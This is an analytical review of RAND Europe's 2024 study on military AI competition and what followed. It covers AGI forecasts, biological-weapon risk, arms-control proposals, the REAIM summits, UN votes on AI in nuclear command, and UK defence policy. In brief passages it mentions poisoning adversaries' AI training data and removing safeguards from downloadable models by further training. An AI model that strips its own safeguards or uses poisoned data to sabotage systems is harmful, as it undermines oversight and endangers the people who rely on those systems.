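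The Global AI Index, which the report reproduces, ranks the UK fourth in the world overall but 24th for infrastructure, which shows how uneven a middle power's AI capabilities can be. Britain has since tried to improve its infrastructure through a £31 billion investment partnership with American cloud, AI and chip companies, described by Negele and colleagues. The government presents the partnership as part of becoming an "AI maker, not an AI taker". However, the data centres may be British only in location, and Black and colleagues had warned that reliance on foreign suppliers of compute can limit a country's freedom of action. A partnership of this kind seems likely to increase that reliance.

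Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Finland and the Netherlands all do well in the index for their size. The report credits their agility and close links between government, industry and universities. All but the Netherlands also have conscription and plan mainly to defend their own territory, so they can design AI for a few specific situations, as Israel has done with air defence. This is plausible, but the index measures AI in general and does not directly measure how armies use it. Mistakes are also more dangerous for small states. The Belfer Center paper adds that training a national model from scratch remains too expensive for them, so the cheaper route into military AI may make them dependent on a foreign company.

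### Non-state actors and biological weapons

AI companies are the most powerful non-state actors in the report. Governments need their expertise to write rules, which gives the companies a chance to shape those rules in their own interest. Terrorists could use AI to recruit, plan attacks and predict how security forces will respond. States such as Iran could give AI-enabled drones to armed proxies, deny responsibility for how the proxies use them, and keep the proxies obedient by controlling the algorithms. The Houthis and Hezbollah have already used drones, forcing militaries to defend expensive ships and bases against cheap weapons.

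Black and colleagues put biological weapons among their leading concerns, but say initial evidence suggested that fears about the language models of the time were exaggerated. Part of this evidence came from other RAND researchers, who had found that teams planning a biological attack with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams using only the internet.

That reassurance was soon out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The companies were unable to rule out a danger, which is much weaker than showing that it exists, so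 their decisions don't prove that the 2024 judgement was wrong at the time, but they do mean that it can't be relied on for current models.

Negele and colleagues point out that users can remove some safeguards from downloadable models by training them further, and that specialised biological design tools raise separate worries. A terrorist group would not need the best model if a slightly older one was good enough and had no working safeguards.

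### AGI, from theory to planning scenario

"Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" divides AI into narrow systems that do one task, broad ones that can handle several at less than human level, and strong ones such as AGI. It calls AGI "largely theoretical" but lists it among the gravest concerns. These judgments are consistent, since an unlikely event can deserve attention if it would be disastrous and preparing for it takes years.

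The likelihood has changed most. "Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" said in 2024 that AI could not yet match people's ability to generalise, adapt and make strategic decisions in unfamiliar situations. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues still found a "jagged frontier", with models that won gold medals in mathematics unable to reliably run a small vending machine business. Some of that gap has since closed. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar environments that people can solve, and the best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Directing a campaign against an enemy who lies and adapts is harder than any such test, but defence planners can no longer safely assume that AI cannot generalise.

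Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is narrower than some definitions because it excludes physical labour. They reviewed about 300 sources, compared published forecasts, and looked for shortages of compute, data or new algorithms that might stop progress. They found none that clearly would, and judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. They present this as a scenario worth planning for, not a prediction, but it is still a shift for RAND Europe, which 15 months earlier had treated AGI as "largely theoretical".

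AGI is also the strongest challenge to the 2024 report's doubts about first-mover advantage. If AI could do the work of scientists and engineers, the leading country might use it to improve its AI and weapons faster than others could copy them. It could then decide which other countries got access, and on what terms. But economists disagree about how much AI will increase growth. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others expect growth of more than 10% every year. New weapons have also rarely changed the military balance quickly.

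The political scientist James Fearon makes a more specific objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because it could never test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off the network. He is more worried that AGI would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, which is close to the 2024 report's concern about non-state actors. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders might attack a rival's AGI project anyway if they believed it was about to succeed.

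Black and colleagues also call it a false choice to focus either on AI's present harms, such as bias and lost privacy, or on the risk of human extinction, because major governments and technology companies have the resources to deal with both. They add that progress on smaller problems, such as keeping AI from targeting nuclear command systems, could build trust for tackling the larger ones. They are right in principle, but officials have limited money and time, and the report itself justifies its list of ten priorities on the same grounds.

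### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, the first two contributors to the Perry World House collection, disagree about whether the race should go faster. Kreps thinks the years before AGI arrives are the most dangerous, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares these years with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster development would shorten the time before AGI, if rivals could see each other's progress through published test results or the energy their data centres use. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an opponent might interpret a threat.

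Brundage thinks speed makes the race dangerous because companies in a hurry neglect safety. Developers once held back finished models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. A foreign government could also steal a model from a company that had neglected security and use it more recklessly.

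Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which leaves little uncertainty to shorten and little time to make systems safe. Progress in 2026 has looked closer to Brundage's forecast.

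Even on Kreps's timeline, racing that cut the uncertain period from 20 years to five would reduce the total risk only if it raised the risk in each year less than about fourfold. Kreps proposes combining speed with openness, but that is hard to do. A country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind, as Kreps accepts, and the closer the race, the more each side has to lose by revealing its progress first.

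## What the report recommended and how it was received

In "Strategic Competition in the Age of AI", Black and colleagues propose eight actions for the UK and its allies, in three groups. Openness between rivals is central to these proposals, which encourage governments to build trust with competitors while undermining hostile states' military AI.

| Aim | Action |
|---|---|
| Gain more from military AI | Invest in AI and adopt it faster across defence, while preparing the country for hostile use and accidents |
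| Limit what adversaries gain from it | Run a sustained campaign to restrict or slow their military AI, or make it more expensive |
| Shape international governance | Lead in raising awareness of the risks and sharing what is known about them |
| | Develop confidence-building measures with allies and competitors |
| | Build global norms through talks open to many states, companies and civil society |
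| | Pursue small-group deals on nuclear and biological risks at the same time |
| | Study how AI can help verify agreements, and how to verify agreements about AI |
| | Over time, merge today's scattered initiatives into firmer institutions |

Six of the eight concern governance, but the first action is probably the most expensive.

### Adopting AI faster

Much of the report's advice on adopting AI will be familiar to anyone who follows British defence procurement. It says the ministry needs skilled staff, usable data and computing power, and needs to buy software differently. The ministry should quickly field a system that does 60–80% of the job and improve it with user feedback, rather than specify a complete system and wait years for it. The report acknowledges that governments have tried this before and that earlier reforms failed because of short-term thinking, lack of money, turf wars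 and inertia. It also describes the view that armed forces should give up some older equipment and programmes to make room for AI, but doesn't name any the UK should cut.

No single department is responsible for preparing the country for an AI shock, such as an attack on financial markets, interference in an election or a serious accident. Defence could only support this work. It might easily be neglected, since each ministry could assume another was doing it.

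### Weakening adversaries' AI

The second group of actions covers the whole life of an adversary's AI system. Before it is built, governments can control exports of chips, protect training data, prevent the theft of designs and monitor energy use to find hidden data centres. Once it is in use, they can sabotage it, poison its data or, in a war, attack it physically or electronically. Sometimes it may be enough to make an enemy commander stop trusting the software's recommendations. Western governments could also offer other countries an alternative to Chinese and Russian military AI, including help with democratic oversight.

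The report isn't entirely clear about who the adversaries are. Its summary mentions terrorists and "hostile / rogue states", which could mean a fairly small group. But its example of export controls is the American and Dutch effort to limit China's production of advanced chips, and China is also its example of a competitor with which to build confidence.

### From talks to treaties

Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation cited in the study, counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI by 2024. Black and colleagues advise governments to start with easier subjects, non-binding promises and small groups, then work towards binding agreements.

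Governments disagree about which risks are serious, so *Strategic Competition in the Age of AI* recommends that they share knowledge and compare their views before negotiating solutions. Next, it recommends confidence-building measures, some of which go beyond the usual hotlines and incident reports. For example, a state could signal how much autonomy its drones have, particularly in a crisis. Rivals could also avoid jamming each other's drones, so that a drone can still contact a person before it acts.

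That last idea would be hard to sustain because jamming is a common defence against drones. It might work for surveillance drones over a disputed sea, but an army is unlikely to let attack drones through just to keep their operators informed.

Norms could then commit states to keep a certain level of human control over a military task, for example, or not to use AI to forge information about nuclear forces. The small-group deals on nuclear and biological risks would be pursued at the same time, because the report argues that action on these risks can't wait for worldwide agreement.

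"Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" leaves treaties until last because non-binding promises are easier to agree, can reveal where states differ and allow companies and smaller countries to take part. The report also shows distrust of some governments that propose treaties. Its discussion of the toolkit says that authoritarian states have often proposed binding rules, for example on space, while planning to bend or break them. Its table of lessons from other fields puts this more cautiously, as a concern about Russian and Chinese proposals. The difference matters because a government that believes the stronger claim has little reason to negotiate.

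### Lessons from warships, warheads and satellites

The report bases its case for patience largely on nuclear history. American and Soviet talks in the 1950s achieved little, and it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. Later treaties limited the number, range and location of certain weapons. The superpowers also agreed not to interfere with each other's early warning systems or with the means each used to check compliance. Unofficial talks took place alongside official ones, and small states with technical expertise, such as Sweden, helped mediate. Black and colleagues worry that serious progress on AI may also have to wait for a disaster or a near miss.

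The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement may be a more practical model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between their forces at sea, and on ways to report, defuse and learn from incidents. An agreement like this regulates conduct, so neither side has to open its software to inspectors. A captain can see whether another vessel has come too close, and a pilot could judge the same of a drone. The model helps less with promises about human control, because nobody outside a command bunker can see whether a person approved a launch.

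The UK led an effort at the UN to define responsible behaviour in space. Russia and others blocked the result, but "Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" still considers the talks useful because they included industry and civil society. Some states have also promised individually not to test anti-satellite missiles. Breaking that promise in secret would be difficult because other countries can detect the debris from a test, but they have no comparable way to check a promise not to add AI to a command system.

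Software is hard to verify partly because it can be copied across a border almost instantly. An inspector allowed to read the code would learn only what it did that day, and the inspection might expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Chips, data centres and power supplies are easier to monitor, but knowing how much computing power a country has doesn't reveal how it is used. The report recommends starting with an incomplete verification system and improving it. That is sensible for research, but a treaty relying on such a system would offer little protection against a determined cheat.

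### One risk through every step

These measures could be combined to address AI in nuclear command and control, for example. Governments would agree on what they mean by AI in this setting and which uses concern them. One of them could declare a moratorium on adding AI to its own systems and hope that others followed. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, perhaps joined by India, Pakistan or even North Korea, could then promise to keep a person in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. They could also promise not to attack each other's command systems with AI or uncrewed weapons.

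AI-based targeting might be accurate enough to let a state manage with fewer warheads, and Black and colleagues suggest that this could give it something to bargain with in arms control talks. But the same accuracy could make a rival fear a first strike.

The United States and China have since made a version of the central promise. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, noted that the two countries had never said this together before. The statement came ten weeks after RAND published the study, but it built on the two governments'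 own dialogue about AI, and there is no evidence that RAND influenced it.

The readout doesn't define human control or describe any way to check it, so a president who has five minutes to approve an option chosen by software is still formally in control.

A year later, UN members tried to go further with a resolution demanding human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, in wording reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This covers much more than the final decision to use the weapons. For example, the resolution would rule out letting AI interpret radar data without much supervision, even if a president made the final decision.

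The UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. However, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state opposed it or abstained, including the UK, whose ministries had commissioned RAND's advice on leading in this field.

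### Building trust while sabotaging

Whether reassurance can work depends on the kind of problem states face. Black and colleagues quote earlier work by Michael Horowitz and others, who argued that states seeking informal rules on military AI face a coordination problem more than a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of coordination problem, each state is content to hold back if it is confident its rival will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by going ahead whatever its rival does. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was more pessimistic in February 2026, telling Reuters in comments carried by Dawn that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma.

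The difference is easier to see with made-up scores for a state deciding whether to keep AI out of its nuclear warning system. Higher scores are better.

| The state's choice | Score if its rival keeps AI out | Score if its rival adds AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out | 4 | 0 |
| Add AI, in a coordination problem | 3 | 2 |
| Add AI, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps AI out, a state that also keeps it out scores 4*p* on average. In the coordination problem, adding AI scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so keeping it out is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Hotlines and published doctrine could raise a state's estimate of *p* above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding AI scores 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is higher than 4*p* for every *p*, so reassurance achieves nothing unless inspections and penalties change the scores.

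Sabotage lowers each side's estimate of *p*. The toolkit includes covertly poisoning training data and sabotaging AI systems before any open war. A state that discovers tampering in its logistics software will wonder what else its rival has accessed, and may no longer believe a promise to leave its nuclear systems alone. Sabotaged software could also fail during a crisis in ways the saboteur never intended.

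"Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" argues that governments need both strength and dialogue. Strength gives a state influence over its rival's behaviour, while trust and compromise keep cooperation on the biggest dangers from breaking down. The report acknowledges that balancing the two is difficult, calling it "a delicate dance".

The Cold War partly supports them, since both superpowers kept building weapons while they negotiated. But the superpowers also accepted that certain systems were off limits. Black and colleagues propose similar protection for nuclear command, but don't connect it to their advice on sabotage or say what else governments should leave alone. Early warning satellites and their supporting software would be obvious candidates. Without such limits, the second group of actions could easily undo the third.

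### Summits with fewer signatures

Wider diplomacy has made less progress than the gradual approach requires. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the report described as a promising forum for building norms. The UK co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, where 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed the final document, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the document included a non-binding clause on human control over nuclear use and that China did not sign. RAND published the report three days before the summit opened, but the two ministries had already seen a draft, so it could have informed the British position.

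The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, drew less support. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration at the time. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including the UK, France and Pakistan. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, although both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and the United States had also endorsed the second's.

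The nuclear clause was also gone from the summit document. The summits' own expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts to share knowledge. The document included none of these, according to Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

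This is a problem for RAND's approach. Nuclear powers could be expected to avoid a binding commitment, but a forum and an expert network are modest early steps that should have been easier to agree on. Harjani and Liu think states were wary of the resources needed to sustain new bodies. If so, the "quick wins" may take longer than RAND hoped.

Support for discussing military AI remains broad. In November 2025, a UN committee passed a more general resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia, two of the countries whose participation matters most, were among the opponents.

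Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference did not adopt the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many countries wanted, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks require consensus, so one country can block a deal.

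The result fits RAND's expectation of little near-term scope for global treaties. States that want binding rules could sign their own treaty, as others did on landmines, but Black and colleagues point out that the United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine treaty, which limited its effect.

### British defence policy after the study

Adoption has been a problem in the UK as well. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee's *MOD must learn from Ukraine and embrace AI* criticised the gap between what the Ministry of Defence said about AI and what it did. The committee said that the ministry often treated AI as a novelty and that its Defence AI Strategy gave few details of how change would happen. The committee wanted the coming Strategic Defence Review to reflect an "AI-enabled world".

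The government published that review in June 2025. It set a target of 2027 for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. The target is consistent with the first action RAND recommended, but the ministry had been aiming to adopt AI faster since its 2022 strategy, so the review is poor evidence of RAND's influence.

### A quiet reception

The UK government published the study, which gave it some official visibility but did not commit ministers to its recommendations. Little public response can be traced, and the trade press covered the parts of the study that suited its readers' interests. Biometric Update's *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy* focused on manipulated information, surveillance and repression. GovConExec's *Global Action Plan Needed to Address Military AI Risks, Opportunities* emphasised the call for action and summarised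 the three groups of measures.

Neither article mentioned escalation or nuclear deterrence, although these were among the study's four leading concerns. GovConExec wrote "multilateral" where RAND wrote "minilateral", which lost the idea that small groups could act before everyone agreed. Both articles mostly relayed the findings and quoted no outside expert who might have challenged them.

There is no known citation of the study in Parliament. Black testified to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee before the ministries commissioned the work. The Defence Committee's complaint about rhetoric resembles a passage in the study about political ambitions exceeding budgets, but many people in British defence were making the same complaint, so the resemblance doesn't show that the committee used the study.

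Black and colleagues promised follow-on work to inform the UK's strategy for international engagement. They suggested wargames, scenarios, a comparison of states' actual strengths, and "red teams" to look for flaws in proposed policies. These would address weaknesses in a study completed in a month. For example, a red team could have tested whether sabotage and confidence-building can coexist. RAND's later publications on future warfare and AGI cover some of the same subjects but concentrate on American military choices and Europe's preparedness, not on a British diplomatic strategy. Ministries can commission this kind of work without publishing it.

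The report's clearest scholarly follow-up is a 2026 book chapter by its lead author, Black, which gives more prominence to good governance and regulation as sources of national competitiveness, alongside talent, data and compute. Black still makes the report's main recommendation, to combine hard and soft power to manage competition and avoid unintended escalation, despite the poor results of diplomacy since its publication.
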